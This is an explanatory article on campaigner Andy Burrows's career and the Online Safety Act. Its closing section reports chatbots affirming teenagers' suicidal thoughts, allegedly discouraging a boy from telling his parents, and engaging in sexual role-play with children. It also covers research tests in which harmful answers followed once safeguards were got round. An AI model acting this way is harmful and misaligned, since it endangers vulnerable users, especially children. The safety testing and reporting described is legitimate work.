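# Andy Burrows: his career from the NSPCC to the Molly Rose Foundation, and his campaign on AI chatbots

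## Who is Andy Burrows, and what did he campaign for at the NSPCC?

Andy Burrows is a British campaigner for children's online safety. He is the first chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, and previously led online safety policy at the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC), a large British children's charity. Much of his work at the NSPCC concerned what should go into the Online Safety Bill, which became the Online Safety Act in 2023. The Act requires online services to protect users from illegal content, and children from harmful content.

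The Online Safety Act now frames the British debate about AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer users in generated text or speech, and Burrows is one of the people Parliament consults. In September 2025 he gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, as recorded in its *Online Safety Act* (2025). The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, had questioned him about the Bill three years earlier, when she was an MP. In April 2026 he appeared before the Commons Education Committee, according to Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026). The talking points for his podcast interview in Parent Zone's *Towards a Safer Future* included whether AI regulation is learning from the mistakes made with social media, an issue he had worked on for years.

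### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in London, died in November 2017. The inquest, in September 2022, heard that she had interacted with 16,300 pieces of content on Instagram in her last six months, and that 2,100 of them concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. The coroner, Andrew Walker, found that the platforms' algorithms had selected some of the material and shown it to her without her asking. He concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects ...", which makes the content a contributing cause of her death. In a report on preventing future deaths, he suggested separate platforms for adults and children, age checks, more control for parents, and keeping records of what children view.

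Molly Russell's father, Ian, co-founded the Molly Rose Foundation in 2018 and chairs it. The foundation aims to prevent suicide among young people.

The Online Safety Act applies mainly to search engines and to user-to-user services, where people can come across content that other users have created or shared. Companies must assess the risk that users will meet illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. If children are likely to use a service, the company must also protect them from certain legal but harmful material, such as content encouraging self-harm. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice on how to comply and can fine companies up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It does not rule on individual posts. Kevin Bakhurst, then an Ofcom director, told MPs that there might be 25,000 platforms in scope and that the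 only manageable method was to look at companies' systems (Hansard, *Online Safety Bill (First sitting)*, 2022).

### From consumer policy to child safety

Before joining the NSPCC in 2017, Burrows worked for several consumer bodies and was head of policy at Citizens Advice, the national advice charity, according to his biography at TechTarget. At the NSPCC he was head of child safety online policy. The job covered the charity's policy programme on online harms and its lobbying of government, Parliament, regulators and tech firms, according to a profile on the webinar site BigMarker. In the seven months from October 2021, he gave evidence to a Commons sub-committee on online harms, to the Petitions Committee's *Tackling Online Abuse* (2021) inquiry, and to the Public Bill Committee, the group of MPs who went through the Bill line by line.

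He left the NSPCC between May 2022, the month of that last hearing, and October 2023, when he began advising the Molly Rose Foundation, according to its *Andy Burrows Appointed as First MRF CEO*. The foundation's *Our People* also lists work as a policy consultant and strategist, which probably fills part of the gap. In May 2022 the Bill was still well over a year from passing, so some of the changes described below may have come after he left.

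### The NSPCC's demands

In *Second Reading of the Online Safety Bill* (2022), a briefing for MPs, the NSPCC said that four years earlier it had "secured" the government's first commitment to legislate. By 2026, in *How can we help make children safe online?*, it said only that its Wild West Web campaign "helped lead to" the Act. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since Ian Russell and many others were pressing for the same law. It also has some outside support. In May 2022 Chris Philp, the minister in charge of the Bill in committee, thanked the NSPCC and the Children's Commissioner for England and said their interventions had produced a number of changes.

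The NSPCC's central demand was a duty of care, a general legal duty on a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The government's 2021 draft Bill had separate duties for illegal content and for legal content that harms children, and the NSPCC wanted to add one overarching duty. During the hearing for the Sub-Committee on Online Harms and Disinformation's *Online safety and online harms* (2021), the Conservative MP Giles Watling asked Burrows whether such a duty would infringe free expression. Burrows thought it need not, because the duty would apply to how companies design and run their sites, and Ofcom already had a record of weighing free speech against other rights. He also distinguished freedom of expression from freedom of reach. Campaigners use this distinction to argue that the right to post something does not include a right to have an algorithm spread it.

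By the following May he was defending what the Bill already contained. He told the Public Bill Committee that many companies wanted a prescriptive checklist they could complete and forget. He wanted them to keep looking for foreseeable harms and design them out, an approach known as safety by design. One company had told him that data on grooming was "a bad headline today and tomorrow's chip shop wrapper". He wanted companies to offer livestreams and voice chat, where detection lagged behind that for text, only if they had good safeguards.

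The Act does not include the single general duty. It uses the phrase "duties of care" in its headings and has risk assessment at its core, but it sets out a list of duties divided by type of content. Burrows later complained, while at the Molly Rose Foundation, that Ofcom had turned that list into a checklist.

Burrows's consumer background shows most clearly in his less famous demand for a children's advocate funded by tech firms. He wanted MPs to create something similar to the arrangement in the energy and postal markets, where a levy on companies pays for Citizens Advice to represent customers, on the principle that the polluter pays. The advocate would warn Ofcom early about new harms, so that the regulator did not miss a whole cycle of risk assessments before noticing them. It would also help charities counter the influence of, as he put it, some of the largest companies in the world.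 Philp suggested that the Bill's super-complaints, which let approved organisations bring a systemic failing to Ofcom, would serve the same purpose. Burrows welcomed them and said there was scope to go further. The Act includes super-complaints but does not provide for a funded advocate.

Burrows's main point about grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child in order to abuse them, was that the harm moves between services. Abusers find children on open social networks, often through friend suggestions, and then take them to livestreaming or encrypted messaging sites, so no company sees the whole path. He told the Sub-Committee on Online Harms and Disinformation that firms swapped warnings informally, sometimes because an employee knew someone who had moved to a rival, and he wanted a legal duty on them to work together. He also wanted the Bill to cover "breadcrumbing",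 meaning posts that fall short of a crime but help abusers find each other and, eventually, illegal images.

Burrows gave evidence alongside Susie Hargreaves, then chief executive of the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images and has them removed. She was more cautious, saying that companies already shared digital fingerprints of known images and that their technologies differed too much for any one fix to work across all of them. Facebook's apps accounted for more than half of recorded grooming offences, one of Burrows's best-known figures, but he said this was partly because Facebook reported far more abuse than its competitors did.

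NSPCC's *Report Stage of the Online Safety Bill* (2022) shows that the charity was still seeking amendments on child abuse that July. It got part of what it wanted, because the Act requires companies to manage the risk that someone uses their service to commit or facilitate a priority offence. This covers some of the activity around abuse images as well as the images themselves, but the Act places no general duty on companies to co-operate. Burrows had also asked MPs to remove the test that limits the child safety duties to services with a significant number of child users, because he feared that a site such as OnlyFans could use it to avoid those duties. The test stayed in the Act. A change he supported for bereaved families was more successful. He had told MPs how long Ian Russell had waited for companies to hand over Molly's data, and under the Act Ofcom can now demand such data when a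 coroner is investigating a child's death.

The NSPCC also wanted senior managers to be personally liable. Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner, put this to the Public Bill Committee while sitting next to Burrows, asking for criminal sanctions for leaders who failed in their duty of care to children. Burrows tended to be careful about individuals. When the Labour MP Kevin Brennan pressed him in 2021 to call Facebook's record a moral failure on a monumental scale, he would say only that it raised "significant questions" about Mark Zuckerberg and the leadership team. In January 2023 the government gave ground on managers' liability to Conservative backbenchers who were threatening to rebel. The resulting law is narrower than what de Souza asked for, because failing to protect children is not in itself a crime. A company commits an offence if it doesn't comply with an Ofcom decision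 on certain child safety duties, and a manager can be prosecuted if the offence happened through their consent, connivance or neglect.

### The dispute over end-to-end encryption

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can read it. Neither the company that carries the message nor a hacker who breaks into its servers can read it. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage were already using it when Zuckerberg announced in 2019 that Facebook would extend it to Messenger and Instagram's direct messages.

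In a 2021 discussion paper, *Private messaging and the rollout of end-to-end encryption*, the NSPCC warned that encryption would make it harder to detect child abuse images. Platforms convert known images into digital fingerprints, called hashes, and check new uploads against them, including in private messages, but they can't do this once a message is end-to-end encrypted. In 2020 Facebook's services produced 20.3 million of the 21.7 million abuse reports that reached the US clearing house for them, and the NSPCC cited estimates that up to 70 per cent of reports might disappear. Its comparison with WhatsApp, which was already end-to-end encrypted, is more persuasive than the estimate. Britain's National Crime Agency had received around 24,000 referrals in a year from Facebook and Instagram and 308 from WhatsApp, although WhatsApp featured in one in ten of the abuse offences that police linked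 to Facebook's apps. That gap is very large, although other differences between the services may explain some of it.

Burrows was less careful with numbers when he spoke. In October 2021 he told MPs that, without new safeguards, 70 per cent of reports would be lost "at the flick of a switch", presenting the top of an estimate as a prediction. In May 2022 he put the potential loss at 28 million reports in six months, which is hard to reconcile with his own later figure of 31.8 million reports from the whole industry in a year.

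The NSPCC wanted platforms to keep finding abuse themselves, perhaps with software on the user's own device, and to delay end-to-end encryption until they could. It was not asking for a ban on encryption, though critics often wrote as if it were. After Burrows said in March 2021 that platforms were putting on a blindfold, Techdirt's *UK Child Welfare Charity Latest To Claim Encryption Does Nothing But Protect* (2021) treated him as one more person claiming that encryption helps only criminals. The charity's own paper had accepted that encryption was valuable to dissidents, journalists' sources and persecuted groups. In Computer Weekly's *Why we need to reset the debate on end-to-end encryption*, the NSPCC also denied wanting a back door for the police.

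Burrows set out the argument in a Twitter thread on 17 January 2022, posted from his personal account on the NSPCC's behalf. Alec Muffett's *Reactions and foreshadowings of #noplacetohide* reproduces the thread with objections between the posts. Burrows treated privacy against safety as a false binary and asked companies to start from the risk profile of each product. He had told MPs that a social network that suggests children to strangers as friends, then lets those strangers message and video-call them where the company cannot see, is much more dangerous than a separate messaging app, even if the encryption is identical. This is a sound point about design, and it would equally justify removing the friend suggestions and leaving the encryption alone.

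Muffett, a security engineer, replied that "risk" means little unless you say who is attacking whom, and asked about the two in three internet users who are not children. Muffett has argued elsewhere that children, too, will need encrypted messaging as they grow up. The same week, Stephen Bonner, executive director of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, told Computer Weekly that encryption also protects children from criminals and abusers. He told UKTN (2022) that there were other ways to catch offenders, such as infiltrating their groups and acting on victims' reports.

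The technical objection is to client-side scanning, the compromise Burrows came to favour, in which software on the phone checks an image against a list of known abuse images before the message is encrypted. The encryption stays intact, but the message is no longer private between two people, because a program controlled by someone else has checked it first. Whoever controls the list decides what the program searches for, and users have no practical way to inspect it. A government could search for protest leaflets by changing little more than the list. Rashid, May-Chahal and Peersman (2025) also argue, in *Weakening End-to-End Encryption Considered Harmful*, that such proposals leave the root causes of abuse untouched and violate the privacy of the young people they are meant to protect.

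Burrows answered at length in a Substack essay, *The progressive case for tackling the risks of end-to-end encryption*, while the Bill was still before Parliament. He says WhatsApp already checks users' devices for fraud and malware, so the technology exists. He argues that under the Bill, scanning could look only for child abuse images, and any wider use would need a new Act of Parliament. He accuses privacy campaigners of presenting hypothetical risks as inevitable and of setting vulnerable groups against each other. Gay and transgender teenagers, he says, need private messages in repressive countries but are also at higher risk of online sexual abuse. He also argues against relying on victims' reports, because most online abuse comes to light when someone discovers it, and seldom because the child tells anyone.

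The last of these is his strongest answer to Bonner. His answer to the engineers is weaker, because an Act of Parliament limits what British authorities may demand but does not stop another government from ordering the same company to add other material to the list. He calls that danger "largely hypothetical", and the disagreement is over how much weight to give it against abuse that is happening now. He also mocks the messaging app Signal for submitting no abuse reports in a year when the industry sent millions. Signal cannot see its users' messages, so the lack of reports is consistent with his claim that encryption stops platforms from seeing abuse, but it does not show how much abuse takes place on Signal.

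Polling for the NSPCC suggests that the public wants both encrypted messaging and child safety. The charity reported that 33 per cent of adults in a YouGov survey supported encrypted messaging, rising to 62 per cent if firms could first ensure children's safety. The higher figure depends on firms being able to do this, which engineers say is impossible.

Burrows won one change to the draft Bill, which let Ofcom order a company to use scanning technology only after showing that abuse on its service was persistent and prevalent. He had told MPs this was a Catch-22, since encryption hides the evidence. The Act instead requires an order to be necessary and proportionate, and the power covers private messages. The Act does not settle whether Ofcom can use the power on an encrypted service. Ministers told the House of Lords in September 2023 that Ofcom would order scanning only where it was technically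 feasible, and two weeks later the UK government's *End to end encryption and child safety* still urged Meta, Facebook's parent company, to invest in ways of detecting abuse. Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger that December.

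## What has he done as chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation?

Burrows became the Molly Rose Foundation's first chief executive between October 2023, when he began advising the charity, and 28 November 2024, when the Press Association quoted him under that title. The charity had operated without a chief executive for at least its first five years. Ian Russell stayed on as chair of trustees and, according to the foundation, said the appointment would let the charity carry out a new strategy. Both men speak for the foundation and take the same positions, but several of the quotations in its campaigns come from Russell, who also speaks as Molly's father.

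### Research on what teenagers see

The foundation bases much of its argument on two studies from 2025: a test of what TikTok and Instagram recommend and a survey of what teenagers remember seeing.

The Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025) describes how researchers tested TikTok and Instagram by opening accounts posing as a 15-year-old girl in the UK. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they used hashtags to find popular posts about suicide, self-harm and depression, and analysed 514 on TikTok and 450 on Instagram. This trained each platform's recommender system, the software that chooses what a user sees next, to treat the girl as interested in these subjects. In May and June 2025 the researchers watched the recommended videos one after another, 342 on TikTok's For You page and 300 on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed. They classed 96 per cent of the TikToks and 97 per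 cent of the Reels as potentially harmful.

That label covered any video that promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm, referred to a method, or dealt with suicidal thoughts or intense misery and hopelessness in a way that could be harmful when seen in large amounts. Molly Rose Foundation's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), its response to a government consultation, reports that 8 per cent of the Instagram Reels promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm and 20 per cent referred to methods. Even if those two groups did not overlap, about two thirds of the Reels counted only because they dealt with suicidal thoughts, misery or hopelessness. The foundation argues that the danger comes from volume, which was also central to the evidence at Molly Russell's inquest.

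The test showed that neither platform had a safeguard that stopped the feed from filling up with this material, although both accounts had a registered age of 15. It can't show how many real children end up with such a feed, because the researchers had spent months looking at posts on the subject and did not try to copy the way teenagers use the apps. They acknowledge in the report that their results may not match what a typical child would see, even one with these interests. Euronews (2025) told its readers about the account's history, which is important for interpreting the 97 per cent figure. The test also finished before 25 July 2025, when the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children took effect, so it provides a baseline for the Act but no evidence of whether the Act worked.

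Under the new rules, Ofcom wanted children to be able to give negative feedback on what a feed recommends. Both platforms introduced this, but they also let users ask for more of something. When the researchers gave positive feedback on videos about suicidal thoughts, the apps told them to expect more of the same for 30 days. The foundation accused the companies of gaming the requirement. They may instead have built a general "more like this" control and carelessly failed to exclude dangerous topics.

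For the survey, Revealing Reality (2025), a research agency working for the foundation, asked 1,897 pupils aged 13 to 17 in 20 UK schools what they had seen on social media in the previous week. They answered on their own during a lesson, with no parents involved, which probably made them franker than teenagers whose parents sign them up for a research panel. Overall, 37 per cent had seen at least one type of high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders. The figure was 49 per cent for girls and 25 per cent for boys. It was 68 per cent among pupils with low wellbeing and 20 per cent among those with high wellbeing.

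The most serious kinds of content were less common. Five per cent of pupils reported seeing posts that encouraged or promoted suicide, 6 per cent self-harm and 12 per cent eating disorders. The pupils were describing posts from memory, and nobody could check what the posts contained. The wellbeing gap also does not show that the content made anyone unhappy, since teenagers who already feel low may search for such posts, linger on them or notice them more.

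In the survey, 31 per cent of TikTok users and 13 per cent of Instagram users who spent between half an hour and two hours a day on the app had seen any high-risk content there that week. The two studies define harm differently, but the test's feed, in which 97 per cent of videos were potentially harmful, is clearly far from what most teenagers on Instagram get. The findings agree more closely on the cause. More than half of the pupils who had seen content on these subjects said it came through recommended feeds, more than through any other part of the apps.

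TikTok told The Independent that the survey "generalises health and wellness content as inherently risky". The complaint is partly justified for the survey's lower tiers, which include posts about dieting and feeling sad, and which 70 to 80 per cent of pupils had seen. It applies less to the 37 per cent figure, which excludes those posts. In 2025 the foundation published a different report with former Meta employee Arturo Béjar, academics and American campaign groups. They examined 47 of Instagram's 53 safety features for teenagers and found that only eight worked as intended without limitations. Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts, according to *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*.

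The foundation repeated its survey almost a year after the children's duties took effect. Molly Rose Foundation's *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens' exposure to harmful content?* (2026) reports that 34 per cent of respondents had seen high-risk content in the previous week, and describes this as barely changed. That description is fair, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, so a fall of three points could easily be chance in a survey of this kind. The result is still awkward for Ofcom, which had said its measures would "tame toxic algorithms".

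### The case against Ofcom

Burrows's complaint that Ofcom has produced a checklist rests on an argument in the foundation's *A roadmap for a better online future*, published in February 2026. The Act requires the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice to be clear, detailed and technically feasible. The easiest measure to describe in detail and prove feasible is one that some company already uses, so the codes tend to fix current practice in place. The roadmap says they have amounted to little more than "baking in the status quo".

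The roadmap also criticises the "safe harbour" rule, under which a company that follows the codes counts as having complied with the Act. It describes the rule as making regulation a ceiling on children's safety when it should be a floor. The rule gives companies certainty about what the law requires, but it also allows a platform whose protections go further than the codes to cut them back without breaking the law.

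Companies' risk assessments ought to catch whatever the codes miss, but the roadmap says the Act only encourages companies to deal with the risks they find. A company can therefore identify a danger, find no measure for it in the code, do nothing and still comply. Companies may also understate the danger. Ofcom found many problems in the first round of assessments, and the foundation believes that platforms played down the risks from suicide and self-harm content.

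The foundation cites Ofcom's own estimate that the measures to keep the most harmful content out of children's feeds would cost a company about £80,000 up front, then between £3,000 and £20,000 a year. A cheap measure can still work, but estimates this low suggest that Ofcom did not expect the largest platforms to redesign very much.

Burrows's other complaint is that Ofcom is slow to enforce the rules it has. In *Ofcom's failure on online safety is letting children down*, written for the broadcaster LBC, he said that Ofcom had not opened a single investigation into TikTok, Instagram or Snapchat. He said it first acted against a big technology company only after a public outcry over people using Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, to make fake nude images. His most serious example was a pro-suicide forum that he linked to at least 135 deaths in the UK. Ofcom took 11 months to rule that the forum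 had broken the law, and at one stage signalled that it might scale back the investigation. Burrows says it acted only after bereaved parents protested and the foundation produced new evidence that people in the UK were still coming to harm. This complaint is harder for Ofcom to answer than the criticism of the codes, because the wording of the Act does not explain the delay.

According to the roadmap, Ofcom says the law's "clear and detailed" and "technically feasible" tests prevent it from including in its codes the more demanding, results-based measures that Parliament expected. The foundation partly accepts this and wants Parliament to delete both tests. But it also says Ofcom "actively" chose to preserve the status quo, and it asked ministers to consider whether the regulator needed new leaders. Some of the blame lies with the Act. In January 2025 Ian Russell said on television that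 Ofcom's implementation was a "disaster", and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, responded on the same programme by calling the Act itself "uneven and unsatisfactory".

The roadmap proposes a quick repair followed by a new Act. The repair would remove the two tests and the safe harbour, and strengthen companies' duty to act on the risks they identify. The new Act would bring back the general duty of care that Burrows had sought at the NSPCC, this time judged by results. It would require large firms and their senior managers to tell the regulator, without being asked, anything it would expect to know, a rule taken from financial regulation. The Act would also cover app stores, and phones and tablets would have software to detect nude images switched on by default for children. The levy that funds Ofcom would also pay for research by academics and charities. This resembles the industry-funded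 children's advocate that Burrows once asked MPs for, although the foundation could now be one of the charities that receive money.

Age ratings are the roadmap's alternative to a single age limit. They would work much like film ratings. The riskier a service's features, the older a child would have to be to join. Livestreaming and human-like AI chatbots would carry the highest ratings. A company that wanted younger users could get a lower rating by removing its riskier features, so it would have a commercial reason to make the product safer.

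### The under-16 social media ban

Burrows's best-known disagreement is over banning under-16s from social media, an idea supported by people who share much of his aim. When Australia's Senate passed such a ban on 28 November 2024, he called it a "retrograde step", as reported in LBC's *Australian social media ban for under-16s a 'retrograde step', UK charity says* (2024). He said a ban would push dangers and abusers on to gaming and messaging services, and would leave teenagers at a "cliff edge" when they turned 16 and met all the risks at once. He also thought it undermined the purpose of regulation, to make platforms fit for children to use.

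Evasion became a larger part of his case after the Australian ban began in December 2025. *The Online Safety Act*, a Molly Rose Foundation briefing on the first evidence, noted about a month later that Instagram had closed 330,000 accounts in a country with 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, or about one for every eight children. The comparison is weak because many eight-year-olds never had an Instagram account. The same briefing says that platforms as a whole closed 4.7 million accounts, nearly two per child. Better evidence came in March 2026, when Australia's online safety regulator found that seven in ten parents whose children already had accounts said the children were still on the platforms.

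The briefing also reported that some children who did lose access told Kids Helpline, an Australian crisis service, that they felt cut off from people who supported them. One in ten of the 12- to 15-year-olds who went to the youth mental health service Headspace named the ban as a factor. The foundation called the Headspace figures highly preliminary.

Before the UK government decided, 42 child protection charities and online safety groups signed a statement against a social media ban, along with academics and some bereaved families. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Children's and online safety campaigners issue joint statement on social media ban* lists the NSPCC and the children's rights group 5Rights as signatories. Ian Russell, speaking for the foundation, said bans treat the symptoms and let platforms escape responsibility. Chris Sherwood, the NSPCC's chief executive, said social media was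 a lifeline for children who feel shut out offline.

In its consultation response of May 2026, the foundation added an argument from economists at the University of Chicago. They expect compliance with a ban to fall over time, because ignoring it is easy and obeying it while friends do not does serious harm to a teenager's social life. The foundation wanted a properly enforced minimum age of 13 on social media, messaging services and high-risk games. Platforms could offer personalised recommendations to under-16s only if they passed a series of tests, including limits on harmful content. The foundation also proposed restrictions on autoplay and infinite scroll. A minimum age of 13 would face some of the same difficulties as a ban, since it also depends on age checks that children will try to get round.

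The foundation is inconsistent about how much proof a policy needs. In the January briefing it said that no high-quality study had tested the effect of removing social media from healthy under-16s, and that the burden of proof should fall on those who propose a ban. In May it said that gaps in the evidence about harmful design should not prevent action. A higher standard for the ban is defensible, because a ban takes away friendships and support as well as risks, but its supporters can reasonably ask why only their policy must wait for trials.

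With a decision close, Burrows told BBC Breakfast that he would be "dismayed" if the UK copied Australia's ban on social media for under-16s. He said the policy looked like something worked out "on the back of a fag packet" and that its supporters were offering parents false hope, according to *Social media ban for under-16s would be unenforceable, charity warns*.

The government announced the ban on 15 June 2026. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told MPs that companies had had countless chances to protect children, that parents needed a clear rule, and that a ban would set a new social norm. According to Hansard's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s* (2026), she said that nine in ten parents who answered the consultation wanted a ban, as did three quarters of parents in a representative survey. The second figure is the better guide, because people with strong views are more likely to answer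 a consultation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) nonetheless described the policy as "backed by 9 in 10 parents". Even among young people who responded, two thirds agreed that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms, according to the department's *Growing up in the online world* (2026).

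Kendall said bereaved families had told her that delay could make things worse for children, and she credited them with campaigning for the ban. Other bereaved parents, including Ian Russell, opposed it. The Conservative frontbencher who replied to Kendall told MPs that Russell thought the policy was wrong and cynically timed, coming three days before a by-election.

Kendall also answered the objections that Burrows and others had raised. She accepted that many children would get round the ban, but said it was as much for future generations as for today's teenagers. To stop harm moving elsewhere, the government would also bar under-16s from livestreaming and from contact with strangers on other services, including games. To avoid a cliff edge at 16, both features would be off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. In July the government proposed default overnight curfews for the same age group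 (Shehadi, 2026, *UK embraces social media curfews for teenagers*). The answers on displacement and the cliff edge are substantial, but the answer on evasion depends on social norms changing, which the Chicago economists doubt. The foundation did not soften its position. In its June briefing, it warned that most children would probably keep their accounts while platforms escaped the pressure to make them safe.

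A petition against the ban closed in August with 217,682 signatures, and MPs scheduled a debate on it for 2 November, according to UK Parliament's *Do not ban social media for under 16s*. In September the government still expected to present the regulations by the end of the year and start the ban in spring 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026).

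On 7 December 2026 the government, by then led by Andy Burnham, set 26 May 2027 as the start date for the ban on social media for under-16s. *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026) lists the platforms the government expects the ban to cover, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Reddit and Discord, a chat service that the roadmap had criticised Australia for leaving out. Ofcom will publish the final list in May and will get an extra £20 million next year from industry fees. The ban will apply to sites that let users see other people's posts and have either an infinite feed or "persuasive features" such as likes, disappearing stories or recommendation algorithms.

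A platform that removes those features will fall outside the ban. Companies can therefore keep their younger users by changing the product, an incentive similar to the one Burrows wanted age ratings to create. Anna Sabine, the Liberal Democrats' culture spokesperson, counted this exemption among the plan's loopholes. She also warned, much as Burrows had in 2024, that children would move to smaller and possibly more harmful platforms.

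## How did AI chatbots enter his campaigning, and what harm does he say they do?

AI chatbots entered Burrows's campaigning in October 2024, when The Telegraph found that users of Character.AI, a platform where people create and talk to chatbots with names and personalities, had made imitations of Molly Russell and of Brianna Ghey, a 16-year-old whom two teenagers murdered in 2023. *'A gut punch'* (Carroll, 2024) reports that someone had also made one of Brianna's mother. Burrows called making the chatbots a "sickening action" that would cause more heartache to everyone who loved Molly, and said regulation of both AI and user-generated platforms could not come soon enough.

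The BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai* reports that Character.ai said it took safety seriously and moderated characters proactively and in response to reports. The company deleted the imitations after learning of them. Its terms already banned impersonation, so this was a familiar failure of enforcement, in which users posted something cruel and the company did not notice.

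A lawsuit filed the week before raised a different danger. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, had sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She said he had become obsessed with one of its persona chatbots, which present themselves as a human-like character, friend or partner, and that the conversation itself had harmed him.

Burrows turned to Ofcom in April 2025, after the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in romantic and sexual role-play with users, including children. Meta called the newspaper's testing manipulative and unrepresentative of normal use, but changed its products. In LBC's *Regulation of AI chatbots is ‘muddled and confused’, charity warns* (2025), Burrows said that companies were rushing out chatbots without basic safeguards as they competed for market share. He called Ofcom's response "muddled and confused" because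 the regulator had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties. An Ofcom director told MPs the same day that the legal position was "not entirely clear", which lent some support to his criticism.

That summer the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported on internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta said the guidelines were a mistake and announced interim changes. The Molly Rose Foundation then wrote to Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, asking her to consider investigating Meta. The published text is undated, but LBC ran it alongside Liz Kendall's first policy move as technology secretary, which places it in early September 2025. Ian Russell wrote it, according to de Wolfe's *Molly Rose Foundation flags Meta's 'astounding' failure to protect children*.

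Russell argued that Meta had to complete a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to children by 24 July, and that policies it now called mistaken had stayed in force for several weeks afterwards. He thought this was a prima facie case that Meta had broken the law. Burrows, in a separate statement from the Molly Rose Foundation, went further and said it was "shocking that Meta failed to identify the potential harm" in its assessment. Neither man quoted the assessment. Meta may have missed the risk, or it may have recorded and accepted it, which the foundation believes the Act allows. According to the foundation, Ofcom had still not opened an investigation into Meta in May 2026.

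### Agreement with suicidal thoughts

Burrows's own comments on chatbots are short and mostly about regulators. The detailed case is in the foundation's February 2026 roadmap and May 2026 consultation response, and it relies largely on other people's research. The foundation's own contribution to the chatbot pages of the May response is a poll of adults' concerns, which provides little evidence of harm. It found that 85 per cent were concerned about chatbots giving children harmful mental health advice.

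The most serious claim is about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In February the Molly Rose Foundation said that chatbots consistently produce affirming prompts that "reinforce rather than challenge" suicidal thinking. By May it had softened the wording to "can reinforce".

Both documents cite the same source for the claim, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper on how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The paper mentions sycophancy in its review of earlier research but does not test whether chatbots reinforce suicidal thoughts, so it does not support the claim.

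The foundation also says that teenagers have confided in chatbots during a crisis and had their impulses affirmed, "leading to tragedy". It cites an essay by Laura Reiley about her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg. Rottenberg was 29, not a teenager, according to IBTimes UK's *29-Year-Old Died by Suicide After Turning to ChatGPT* (2026).

Two lawsuits do concern teenagers. Garcia's court filings include transcripts of her son discussing suicide with the chatbot. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. OpenAI called the death tragic and denied responsibility. How much a chatbot contributed to a death can't be determined from transcripts alone. In Molly Russell's case, a coroner heard the evidence and reached a conclusion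 about what contributed to her death. The roadmap describes Character.AI as "already implicated in the death of teenagers", but this is an accusation.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represents Garcia, estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harms they attribute to chatbots, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026). The complaints range from lost sleep and emotional dependency to suicide. They can't show how common these harms are, because they come only from people who sought out a lawyer, but they do suggest that the two lawsuits are not isolated cases.

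### Safeguards in a crisis

The foundation says many chatbots lack "any basic safeguarding measures". Its main evidence is a 2025 test of GPT-5, then OpenAI's new model, by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. CCDH sent the model prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, and classed 53 per cent of the responses as harmful. The figure for the older GPT-4 was 43 per cent, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU programme. GPT-5 did worse on this measure even though it introduced a new approach to answering risky prompts.

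CCDH had published a similar test of ChatGPT, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), shortly before. Its researchers invented three 13-year-olds: a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight and a boy curious about alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each and ran every set 20 times, which produced 1,200 responses, and again they judged 53 per cent harmful. The repeated runs used OpenAI's interface for software developers rather than the app that a teenager would use.

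CCDH used invented children, as the foundation did in its test of TikTok and Instagram, so CCDH has no data on how many real teenagers ask such questions or what they do with the answers.

In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), an American organisation that reviews technology for families, and specialists from Stanford tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. They found that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but were still poor at recognising other mental health conditions in teenagers.

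Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca, whose 2025 research on chatbot safeguards the foundation cites, found much the same in 2026, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. They tested eight popular chatbots on 16 conditions over hundreds of conversations. Most models now withstood repeated attempts to get round their safeguards on suicide and self-harm, where the pair's earlier work had found very little protection. On most other subjects, including eating disorders and drugs, the safeguards were very easy to get round. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had a failure rate of 81 per cent on sensitive mental health questions.

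CCDH's newest test, published on 30 November 2026, looks much less encouraging. Its researchers set up four ChatGPT accounts in the UK, Ireland, the US and Canada, using the birth dates of 13-year-olds. ChatGPT gave harmful responses to 41 per cent of 120 opening prompts on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). The figure reached 82 per cent once the researchers tried to get past the refusals. The 41 per cent figure is the better guide to what a teenager would get by simply asking.

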